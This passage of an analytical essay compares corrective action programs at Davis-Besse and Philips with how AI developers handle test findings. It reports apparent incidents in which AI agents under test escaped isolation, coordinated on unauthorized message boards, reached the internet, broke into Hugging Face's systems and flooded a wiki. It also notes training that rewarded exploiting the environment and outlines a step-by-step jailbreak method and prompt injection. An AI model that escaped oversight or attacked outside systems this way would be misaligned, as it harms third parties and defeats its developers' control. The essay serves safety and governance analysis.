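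| 1998 | More deposits, many of them red or brown | Blamed old gasket leaks | Didn't ask why deposits had grown while the gaskets hardly leaked |
| 1999 | Rust on the filters of radiation monitors | Installed portable air filters and planned a search for leaks in 2000 | Apparently made only routine inspections in 2000 |
| 2000 | About 15 gallons of red-brown deposits from the head's drainage holes | Washed the head and blamed gasket leaks again | Left deposits near the center and recorded no check for corrosion there |
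| 2001 | A request to move the monitors' sampling point | Moved it | Didn't consider that the monitors might be detecting a real leak |
| 2001 | Frequent filter changes, with boric acid present | Mentioned a plan to find the leak | Assigned nobody to track the plan to completion |

The monitors sample the air partly to detect coolant leaks. Staff normally changed the monitors' filters once a month, but from late 1998 they had to change them weekly, and at times daily. In 1999 a laboratory identified the reddish-brown dust on the filters as iron oxide and concluded that it had probably come from a very small steam leak. Boric acid also coated the building's air coolers, which crews cleaned 28 times between November 1998 and February 2002. The engineer in charge began the paperwork for the next cleaning as soon as a crew finished one.

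Staff had reason to suspect some relief valves, which had leaked into the building after staff altered their piping in October 1998. They restored the piping in May 1999, but the leak rate fell only to three to five times its long-term average, and the filters kept clogging. The correction had therefore failed its effectiveness test in substance, if not on paper. But the leak was still below the legal limit of 1 gallon a minute, and the plant kept running. In November 1999 the NRC granted the owner's request to relax a rule that could have forced a shutdown when the monitors were out of service.

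### The cavity

In 2001 operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, and the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the spring shutdown of its Davis-Besse plant. The NRC prepared an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February 2002.

On 5 March, as workers withdrew the machine they had used to repair a cracked nozzle, the nozzle tipped sideways. More than 6 inches of steel should have held it in place, but boric acid had eaten a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches through the steel to the liner. The liner had been holding back the reactor's pressure by itself, which it wasn't designed to do. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water. A US Energy Department summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*,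 classes the event as a near miss and says that workers found the cavity by chance.

The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the plant for not giving safety problems proper attention. It also blamed the NRC, the plant and the industry for not following up on what they knew about leaks elsewhere, and the NRC for not putting together the information it had.

In 2000, an NRC resident inspector knew about the deposits on the head, but he didn't think they were significant and didn't tell his supervisor. By then the resident inspectors knew most or all of what they needed. The plant had unexplained rust and a leak that nobody could find, and staff had found deposits on the head in three inspections in a row.

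In 2001 an NRC team reviewed the corrective action program at Davis-Besse. It chose which reports to examine from a list of shortened descriptions, one of which read: "Inspection of the reactor flange indicated boric acid leakage from the weep holes." The full report gave the color, thickness and quantity of the deposits and included photographs, but the team didn't select it. Nobody had suggested that the team look at the leak, because the NRC's regional staff didn't think the signs of leakage were significant enough to follow up. Regional managers were more focused on other plants, and the task force thought that the NRC's view of Davis-Besse as a good performer may also have kept the agency from putting the evidence together. The plant's own managers believed that the program was working well.

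### What the NRC changed

The NRC required FirstEnergy to get its approval before restarting the Davis-Besse plant, and reminded the company of this in a May 2002 letter (NRC, 2002). The NRC's lessons-learned task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

Some of them led to changes in how the NRC inspects corrective action programs. The revision history of the NRC procedure lists three such changes in September 2003. The agency strengthened resident inspectors' routine reviews of new reports, and it required a review of long-standing problems every two years and another of how each plant uses lessons from other plants. The team inspection stopped covering the use of those lessons in 2026.

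### Foam in Philips breathing machines

Philips Respironics makes CPAP and BiPAP machines, which mostly treat people whose breathing stops during sleep, and ventilators for people who can't breathe well enough unaided. The company put polyester polyurethane foam inside many of these devices to reduce noise. In heat and humidity this foam can break down, and patients may then inhale particles or gases from it.

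An FDA investigator inspected Philips Respironics' site in Murrysville, Pennsylvania, between August and November 2021. The inspection record (FDA, 2021) contains her observations, which aren't a final ruling by the agency. According to the record, the company had the foam tested because of two complaints it received about its Trilogy ventilators in October 2015. By the end of that month, it was emailing its foam supplier about the problem. In November, another Philips company began routinely replacing the affected part in one country. Philips Respironics knew about the replacements but didn't investigate.

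In 2016, laboratory tests confirmed that foam from returned ventilators had broken down, and the supplier said this was likely to happen. A further test showed that another type of foam resisted heat and humidity far better. By the end of 2016, Philips knew about the fault, its probable cause and a possible replacement, but had not opened a CAPA.

On 12 April 2018 the company opened a "CAPA INV", a preliminary file that would become a formal CAPA only if a review board or its delegates approved. It closed the file on 20 June without opening a formal CAPA. It told service staff to replace the foam in Trilogy ventilators periodically but never verified that this was effective. The file didn't cover CPAP and BiPAP machines, some of which contained the same foam.

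In its risk evaluation, the company rated harm as unlikely. It assumed that a patient's airway would filter out the particles, as a healthy person's would, although many people on ventilators have damaged lungs or breathe through a tube in the neck. It also relied on a humidifier or a bacterial filter to stop particles, but a Trilogy ventilator can run without either. According to an internal email that August, tests had confirmed the foam's weakness and the company had decided to keep using it.

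Philips opened a formal CAPA on 19 June 2019, after a service center received four CPAP machines with degraded foam. That was three years and eight months after the October 2015 complaints. Senior managers discussed the foam at every review meeting from January 2020, but according to the FDA record they took no further corrective action until April 2021. By then, tests had found that the degraded foam could cause mutations in cells. Philips announced the recall on 14 June 2021.

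#### How many complaints were there?

The FDA investigator searched Philips's complaints since 2008 for words such as "foam", "particles", "airway" and "black", and found more than 222,000. Citeline's *'A Very Broad Search'* (2021) reports that Philips's chief executive disputed this count. His objection was reasonable, because the search would also match a complaint about a black power cord. Philips's analysis confirmed 1,254 foam complaints from 2014 to April 2021, including 110 from before 2018.

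But that analysis missed 7 of the 17 foam complaints in the company's 2018 file. If it missed the same share of all foam complaints, the true total would be about 2,100 (1,254 × 17/10). An estimate based on 17 complaints is very rough, but it suggests that Philips's count was too low and the FDA's was far too high. Either way, the 2018 risk evaluation counted 17 complaints when the company had already received at least 110.

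After the inspection, Philips told the FDA about the 2018 maintenance change, and the following March the agency's database listed it as a Class I recall, the most serious kind, according to MedTech Dive. How much harm the foam caused is a separate question. Philips' *Respironics FAQ* (2026) states that further tests, which the FDA requested in October 2023, confirmed the earlier results. The company was still testing and dealing with affected ventilators in May 2026. Even if the foam harmed very few people, Philips couldn't have known that when it closed the file in 2018.

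### Where the records went wrong

Davis-Besse and Philips each gave a serious problem a low classification. Davis-Besse treated cleaning the reactor head as decontamination, a routine job for radiation-control staff that usually needed no detailed work instructions. Philips kept its foam file below the level of a formal CAPA. As a result, nobody had to look for corrosion under the deposits at Davis-Besse or check whether replacing the foam stopped the complaints at Philips, although these steps could have shown that the classifications were wrong.

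The companies also defined the problem too narrowly. In 1998 boric acid corroded three of the eight nuts on a valve at Davis-Besse, dissolving one completely. Some of the nuts were carbon steel when they should have been stainless. Some NRC managers saw this as a case of the wrong material, although it was just as much a warning about boric acid. The plant responded with an hour of training on boric acid corrosion, but some of the people who later dealt with the reactor head didn't attend. Some who did attend didn't understand that red-brown deposits meant corroding steel, even though the course test had a question about it. The NRC cited the plant over the valve in 1999 but never checked that it had carried out its corrective actions.

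Several of Davis-Besse's records showed work as complete when it wasn't. The work order for washing the reactor head in 2000 says the crew did the job "without deviations", though deposits remained near the center. The cleaning equipment was gone after one day, and nobody had consulted the engineer leading the work. Quality assurance auditors then praised the "aggressive cleaning". They were independent of the cleaning crew, but they relied on the condition report and hadn't looked at the head or the videotapes of it. An independent reviewer who reads only the file can do little more than check that it is consistent.

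Backlogs made inspection slower and harder. In 1990 Davis-Besse's staff proposed cutting larger openings in the structure around the reactor head so that people could see and clean the whole head. The plant canceled the project in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then deferred it at least 11 times. Between 1991 and 2001 the engineering budget fell by almost 60 percent after adjusting for inflation, and the engineering staff shrank from 218 to 123. Staff didn't report every problem, because whoever reported one often got the job of solving it.

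Trivial reports add to the workload. The NRC's 2001 team relied on short descriptions because a plant writes thousands of reports a year. Proposals to investigate fewer reports, such as NEI 16-07, would free up time, but they depend on staff recognizing which ones matter. Staff at Davis-Besse saw the relevant report three times and thought it was minor.

### CAPA violations in FDA warning letters

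*Analysis of FDA warning letters issued to US medical device companies* (Anderson and Tan, 2023) covers all 355 warning letters from 2013 to 2019 that cited the old CAPA rule for devices. It sorts the 407 violations by the part of the rule broken.

| Requirement | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Establish and maintain CAPA procedures | 293 | 72.0% |
| Document the work and its results | 43 | 10.6% |
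| Analyze data to find quality problems | 34 | 8.4% |
| Verify or validate the action | 18 | 4.4% |
| Identify the action needed | 9 | 2.2% |
| Investigate the cause | 8 | 2.0% |
| Carry out changes in methods and procedures | 1 | 0.2% |
| Inform the people responsible for quality | 1 | 0.2% |
| Send information for management review | 0 | 0.0% |

The first category is so broad that these counts don't show that most of the companies had no written procedure, or that hardly any of them investigated causes badly. The FDA investigator's main CAPA observation at Philips was also that the company hadn't adequately "established" its procedures, yet Philips had a written procedure, then in its thirtieth version. The details under that heading were about a CAPA that the company never opened, a fix that it never verified and complaints that it never analyzed. If the FDA used the category this way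 in other letters, many of the 293 violations could be failures of investigation or verification. An earlier study, which Anderson and Tan cite, covered 2002 to 2007 and found that the most common CAPA violations concerned analysis, investigation, choice of action and verification.

On average, about 58 percent of device warning letters in the period cited CAPA, partly because inspectors looked at it so often. The sample also includes only companies that the FDA had already decided to warn, so it can't show how common poor CAPA systems are or whether companies with better ones make safer devices.

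The number of CAPA letters fell, especially after 2016. This may reflect better compliance, but Anderson and Tan give other possible reasons. The FDA had begun to settle more cases through meetings and less formal letters, and a disruptive reorganization may have delayed others. Inspectors were still recording many CAPA problems at the end of their visits. The FDA said that 82 percent of companies had corrected the violations it observed between 2008 and 2017 before its follow-up inspection. That figure measures only whether companies fixed what inspectors had pointed out, and many would have done so to avoid a penalty.

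### What the NRC's reviews measured

The NRC completed a comprehensive review of its problem identification and resolution inspections in 2020 and identified several changes that could make them more effective. It adopted some in December 2021, making the daily review of new reports part of resident inspectors' general duties. It adopted more in October 2023, including guidance on how to judge whether a plant's program is effective. Inspectors' assessments from before and after that guidance may not be comparable, which makes it harder to use them to study whether better programs lead to safer plants.

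The 2020 review covered how the NRC inspects, so it is weak evidence on whether the plants' own programs prevent accidents. The agency's assessment of its whole oversight process for 2021 is also weak evidence on that question. The NRC concluded that the process met its goals of being objective, risk-informed, understandable and predictable, but a process could meet all four and still miss a corroding reactor head.

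Individual cases give better evidence that parts of these programs can work. In December 1998, soon after the trouble with the corroded nuts, Davis-Besse's staff found a small leak at another valve and planned to fix only that leak. An NRC inspector asked whether this valve might have the same problem as the first valve. When staff removed the insulation, they found a second leak extending around three quarters of a joint, and they reduced it before the acid had damaged any bolts. This extent-of-condition check succeeded, although an outsider had to prompt it.

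The task force also thought that the lessons of the 1998 valve should have led staff to the damaged head by spring 2000. That suggests the plant had a usable method and applied it badly. But if people credit the program with every success and blame every failure on the staff who ran it, no evidence could count against the program.

### Why falling event rates prove little

The nuclear industry has had far fewer accident precursors and sudden shutdowns since 2000. Corrective action programs may well have contributed, but industry-wide figures can't show how much.

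Every American plant must have a program, so there are no similar plants without one for comparison. The legal duty also dates from 1970, long before the improvement. Programs may have improved since then, but owners also replaced old equipment, learned more about which failures matter most and shared more experience with each other. Some troubled plants closed, including Fort Calhoun in 2016, so their problems dropped out of the later figures.

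Comparing good programs with bad ones is difficult too, because competent managers probably produce both a good program and a reliable plant. A plant that improves its program may also look worse for a while, since its staff will report faults they used to ignore.

Luck can also make a useless reform look successful. Suppose 60 plants each average one sudden shutdown a year. By chance alone, about five of them will have three or more in any year. If the owners of those five overhaul their corrective action programs, the plants will probably average about one shutdown the next year, a drop of two thirds or more, even if the overhaul achieves nothing.

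Davis-Besse is a good reason to distrust low event rates as evidence that a corrective action program works. In 2001 the plant had a strong safety record and its leak was within the limit, so a study of event rates that year would have counted its program as a success.

### A fairer test with AI findings

AI developers could get better evidence than nuclear plants can, because they close many findings and can easily repeat the original attacks. For example, a developer with 400 lower-grade findings ready to close could pick 200 at random for an independent closure review and close the rest in the usual way. Six months later, testers who don't know which group each finding was in would retry all 400 attacks, along with new variants.

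If the review halves the share of findings that recur, from 20 percent to 10 percent, a trial of this size has about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 50 findings in each group, the chance would be about 30 percent, so a small developer might need to pool its results with those of other developers. The most serious findings should all get the review, so the trial wouldn't directly measure its effect on them.

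## What did OpenAI's July 2026 security incident show about following up warnings?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got past the isolation meant to contain them and entered outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. As at Davis-Besse, staff had already seen warning signs. OpenAI's technical report includes enough dates to compare the company's follow-up with what a nuclear corrective action program would require.

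### Eight weeks of decisions

| Date | What had happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board during a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
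| 5–6 July | A service that supplies software to the test machines had failed, and responders found that it was compromised | Opened a security incident, fixed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Tests continued |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
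| 19–20 July | A security tool raised another alert | Began stopping the tests, linked the agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Disclosed the incident publicly |

The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses the same sentence with "should have" instead of "could have", which is closer to admitting a mistake.

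Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. The company let three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, work at its offices for six days. They were unpaid and read more than a thousand transcripts. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they studied what the agents did, but OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside their scope. METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations of such cases, according to The Decoder.

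### What the July responders didn't know

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response weren't aware of the message board or of how significant the agents' communication was. Yet at least two groups in the company knew about the board. One team had seen it in use in late May, and the June responders had traced an alert to it only eight days before the July incident was opened.

At a nuclear plant, the May team would have had to file a condition report even if it thought the problem was only a curiosity, and the June responders would have filed another. When the service failed in July, whoever took charge could have looked up its earlier reports, as an engineer would for a pump. OpenAI's teams may have recorded their observations somewhere, but the July leaders didn't have them when they decided how to respond.

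The June alert also needed to be assigned a class. On-call staff had to decide whether to stop a running test, and they understandably let it continue. Models in a cybersecurity test are supposed to attack something, so suspicious activity can look like the test working as planned. But the alert was a recurrence of what had been observed in May, which would have given nuclear screeners a strong reason to put it in a higher class. A higher class would also have taken the decision to continue away from whoever was on call.

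### The fix and the restart

In early July, OpenAI treated the outage mainly as a break-in to one service. Staff removed shared credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and told the software's developer about the flaw. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board.

Rebuilding the service was a correction, in the terms used for the emergency pump. It made the service harder to get through, but the models in the next tests were just as inclined to try. OpenAI later found that unauthorized communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

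In an extent-of-condition review, staff would have looked for other places where agents were doing the same thing. The agents in May were in training runs and those in June were in a cybersecurity test, which would have suggested a problem with the models rather than a fault in one test. The review might still have missed the flaw that agents used next, because nobody knew it existed. Even with the whole company involved after 20 July, the search for affected models took time. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they shut down another version that they had missed.

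A nuclear plant also runs a repaired pump before relying on it. A brief check of OpenAI's rebuilt service on 6 July could have wrongly suggested that it blocked internet access, because three attempts by agents to reach outside addresses failed that day. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

A small trial run might have been misleading too. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests and roughly 1,200 used the new message board. That is 6 percent if the total was 20,000. If agents behaved independently, a trial of 20 agents would have had a 29 percent chance of including no board users. The real chance of missing the problem was probably higher, because most of the 1,200 joined a board that others had already started.

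A trial would have been more informative if it had used tasks the agents couldn't solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents that first left notes for each other in May were also stuck, because they needed a file they couldn't get. With a good record of the May case, the July team could have known to try the restart on unsolvable tasks and watch what the agents did when they got stuck.

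### The German wiki

In early September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The day after the researchers' report, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode.

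The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports the company's explanation that it had treated the episode as a case of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) similar to others it had already shared, while the Hugging Face break-in went through the usual procedure for security incidents. In effect, OpenAI had handled the wiki posts as a research finding. The company also said that neither it nor the wider AI field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said that the company's lawyers hadn't discouraged an investigation.

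The distinction has some basis, since the break-in compromised another company's systems and the wiki posts apparently didn't. But it made the follow-up depend on how a case was first labeled. At a nuclear plant, both cases would have gone to the same screeners. OpenAI made a similar point about the July incident in its technical report, writing that new kinds of agent behavior don't always fit the traditional categories of safety and security.

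OpenAI's statement about standards also needs a qualification. The Next Web points out that the company has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The code might not have helped much here, though. A second Next Web article, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI used it only internally.

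### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on detecting, triaging and investigating critical safety incidents. In August the company announced that it was adding a misalignment protocol to the plan. The protocol is to define which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The listed triggers include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, so an observation like the one in May should now reach people who can act on it.

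OpenAI also now uses automated monitors to read models' written reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so under this rule staff would have been expected to pause the activity, provided the monitor had rated the alert severe enough.

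OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview published on 18 November, includes a section on incident response and disclosure. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop addresses the July failure more directly than the 35-second limit does, because staff had time to stop the test in June but decided not to.

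The restart rules are much closer to nuclear practice than they were on 7 July. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed each kind of work separately and didn't let even lower-risk cybersecurity tests resume automatically. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to check the models' behavior and the new safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases, like those used in nuclear power, as an aspiration.

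#### The reporting framework

On 16 September, eleven days after acknowledging the wiki episode, the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Public report due |
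|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Later, possibly with an initial notice first |

Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The framework favors disclosure even when nobody is sure how much an incident matters, which is close to the low threshold nuclear plants use for condition reports.

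The framework is voluntary, and a case like the Hugging Face one would go on the slowest track. Its deadlines apply only to publication, so OpenAI could publish a case on time while the fault remained unfixed. The framework therefore doesn't replace a system that keeps the record open until someone has verified a correction.

OpenAI released six cases with the framework. In one, models used an internal software service to exchange requests and answers across separate training samples, much as they had before the July incident. The earliest case dated from the previous October, but OpenAI says it observed all six in the last six months, so that case may have gone unnoticed for months.

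### How much of this is hindsight?

The May observation stands out in hindsight. At the time it was one odd result among many, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar results led to nothing. If the company had stopped its tests for each one, it might have done very little testing.

A shared log might not have helped either. If OpenAI's staff had logged 200 unusual results a week, more than 1,100 entries would have followed the late May entry by 5 July. The May entry would have described agents communicating, perhaps under a code for unexpected model behavior, while the July entry would have described a failed service. A responder who searched for the service's name would have found the May entry only if it included that name. Even then, she might have thought it unimportant, as staff at Davis-Besse did with reports of deposits on the reactor head. OpenAI's on-call staff also knew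 about a message board on 27 June and still let the test run.

Hindsight also affects OpenAI's claims about its new safeguards. The company says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But for its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weak evidence that it will catch a different one.

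The objection is weaker against a quick response than against stopping the tests. Filing the May observation would have taken minutes, and searching for related entries before the restart might have taken an hour. Comparing records worked once people tried it. On 20 July, the day after the second security alert, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Two matched credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after its own break-in, which helped both companies realize they were probably investigating the same incident.

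The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to excuse. Responders had just found a serious compromise of a service meant to help contain the agents. Even without knowing about the May observation, they had reason to treat the first days of renewed testing as a trial and have someone watch the agents closely. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, so someone watching closely would have had about three days to catch them before the break-in.

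## What are the strongest objections to using these systems for AI?

Staff can't use a log to decide what a model should do in a doubtful case, and some weaknesses may have no lasting fix, although a shared log and a closely watched restart might have helped OpenAI in July 2026. Most objections of this kind come from people writing about model specifications, jailbreaks, liability or audits. Few of them discuss corrective action programs directly, because there are very few proposals to use such programs for AI test findings.

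### Existing proposals

The closest proposal is a framework from Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, for corrective action after AI failures in robots, aircraft, medical devices and other physical systems. Exponent suggests that companies retrain the model, check whether the fix also covers neighboring weaknesses, have experts approve significant updates, and monitor whether the failure returns. A nuclear engineer would recognize most of these steps. But the framework starts from failures in high-stakes physical systems, and it has no severity classes, deadlines or rule about who may close a case.

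*CEDAR-42001* (2026) applies the ISO/IEC 42001 standard to Cruise, whose driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. It grades two of the failures as major nonconformities. One concerned what the company disclosed and the other how the car behaved after the collision, so the paper lists a separate recommended action for each in a register. This approach is fairly close to CAPA, although it also begins with an accident.

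Some work does the reverse and brings AI into the regulated systems. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) considers AI agents that would help drug makers handle deviations and CAPAs. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) uses the nuclear industry's NQA-1 quality standard as a guide for scientific code written with AI.

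Other writers borrow from nuclear power more broadly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys proposals for risk thresholds, liability rules and predefined lists of reportable incidents. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends the basic cycle of tracking findings, ranking them by risk, fixing them and verifying that the fixes don't cause new problems, but describes it in less detail than a nuclear plant's procedure would.

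### No agreed specification

A pump fails a vibration test when it exceeds a limit set beforehand, but an AI test may have no such limit to define failure. For example, a user might ask a model to write a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely cut its computing costs by half. It is unclear whether the model fails if it writes the paragraph.

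Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 dilemmas like this one for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They checked a sample of answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Three AI judges had the full text, but any two of them agreed only about 70 percent of the time on whether an answer complied.

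The results also depended heavily on how many judges had to object to an answer. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most from each other, all five gave problematic answers 9.7 percent of the time if a majority of judges had to object, and 49.4 percent of the time if one objection was enough. A developer could therefore have about five times as many findings under the one-objection rule. But these scenarios were designed to put good principles in conflict, so ordinary findings should cause fewer disputes.

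Safety frameworks are even harder to use for this purpose because they mostly specify which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this with American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. A capability threshold doesn't specify how likely harm is, and a screener can't use it to decide whether a particular answer is a failure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from AI standards and high-risk industries, with a median score of 18 percent.

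The best reply is that regulated companies write many of their own specifications, as drug makers do when they set yield limits. An AI developer can likewise use its published rules as a specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". It separates hard rules, which users can't override, from defaults such as tone, which they can. Help with attacking a water company would come under the hard rules, so the base64 jailbreak is a failure on any sensible reading. The specification is least clear for milder faults such as flattery, where a wrong judgment usually does less harm.

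A harder problem is that the developer can change the specification after the test. When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and adjusts either the model or the text. Editing the text is sometimes right, just as an engineer may find that the pipe is fine and the drawing is wrong. But it is also an easy way to close a finding without fixing anything. The developer should record any such edit as a changed requirement, with the old wording, the reason and the name of whoever approved it.

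The Model Spec also changes often. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models, so some mismatches between the text and the models' behavior are planned. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganized the guidance around five values to help models use judgment when no instruction applies. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the update also dropped most of the style rules. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the company wants in difficult cases. Screeners mostly need help with the difficult cases. A developer could keep past screening decisions and the reasons for them, so that the next screener at least has a precedent.

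### Weaknesses with no lasting fix

Criterion XVI requires a plant to stop a significant problem from recurring. That may be impossible for jailbreaks, which CNAS calls "fundamental to machine learning". A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, and no set of examples teaches it to sort every request correctly.

Attackers have also become better at finding the gaps. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The attacker adds random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts until some get through, then uses the share that gets through as a score to tell whether a change to the attack text helped. The attacker removes the distortions step by step while keeping the score high, until the attack works on undistorted prompts. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within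 six hours.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a model reads, may be just as persistent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. Databases once had a similar weakness, but programmers can now mark a user's input as data so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model doesn't separate data from commands, because it only predicts the next piece of text. According to The Record, the agency advises managing the remaining risk through design and operation, which might mean limiting what people use the models for.

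Defenses can help even if no fix lasts. CNAS reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's defenses withstood more than 1,700 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak, although testers still found narrower ones. The regulated industries also have ways to keep operating with a known fault or a permanent hazard, and these would suit AI better than a promise of permanent repair.

| Measure | Regulated example | Possible version for a model |
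|---|---|---|
| Compensating measure | Staff patrol an area for fire while a fire barrier is damaged | A separate filter checks answers, and staff review accounts that trigger it |
| Time-limited acceptance | A plant can typically run for 72 hours with one train of emergency feedwater equipment out of service, then must start shutting down | An executive accepts the weakness for 60 days, after which access narrows unless someone justifies an extension |
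| Restricted use | US patients can get thalidomide only through a controlled program, with pregnancy tests for those who could become pregnant | Only verified customers can use advanced cybersecurity functions, or an agent that reads outside web pages can't send email |

Thalidomide is the closest pharmaceutical parallel to a jailbreak. It causes severe birth defects that better manufacturing can't prevent, but it is valuable against some cancers, so a program controls who takes it and under what conditions.

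Each of these measures has a drawback. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious, knowing that they would sometimes block harmless requests. An agent that can't send email after reading a web page is safer but much less useful as an assistant.

Repeated extensions can also make acceptance permanent, as happened with the postponed access openings at Davis-Besse. An accepted finding should therefore stay on the open list, with an expiry date. Someone also has to combine the accepted risks. If a developer accepts 30 weaknesses, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of leading to serious misuse within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 45 percent.

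It isn't clear how much total risk a developer should accept. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI developers often measure only the added risk over a baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's. If every new model is slightly riskier than the last and each comparison looks acceptable, the total risk can grow a lot without anyone deciding to allow it.

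### Frequent releases

An AI developer may replace its model two or three times during a year-long effectiveness review like the pump's.

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Nuclear plant restores an emergency feedwater train or starts shutting down | 72 hours |
| Drug maker tells the FDA about certain faults in drugs it has shipped | 3 working days |
| Device maker answers the FDA's inspection observations | 15 business days |
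| Xcel's staff finish a root cause evaluation | 30 days |
| Xcel's staff finish ordinary corrective actions for serious problems | 60 days |
| Plant reviews the repaired pump over four quarterly tests | About a year |
| OpenAI moves from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol as its flagship | About 4 months at most |
| Anthropic moves from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | About 5 months at most |

At Xcel's pace, investigating and correcting a serious fault could take 90 days, which is most of a model's time as the flagship. A developer with 40 serious findings a year, each open for 90 days, would have about ten open at any time (40 × 90/365). A rule against shipping any model with an open serious finding would therefore block almost every release, and managers would soon find reasons to downgrade findings or waive the rule.

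But the shortest deadlines in the table are as fast as anything an AI developer does. Plants set one deadline for making the situation safe and a much later one for finding the cause and proving that the fix lasted. A developer could likewise require a working filter or restricted access within a day or two, and make that the condition for release while the investigation continues. The later checks can carry over to the new model, and frequent releases help a little because each one is a chance to rerun the old attacks.

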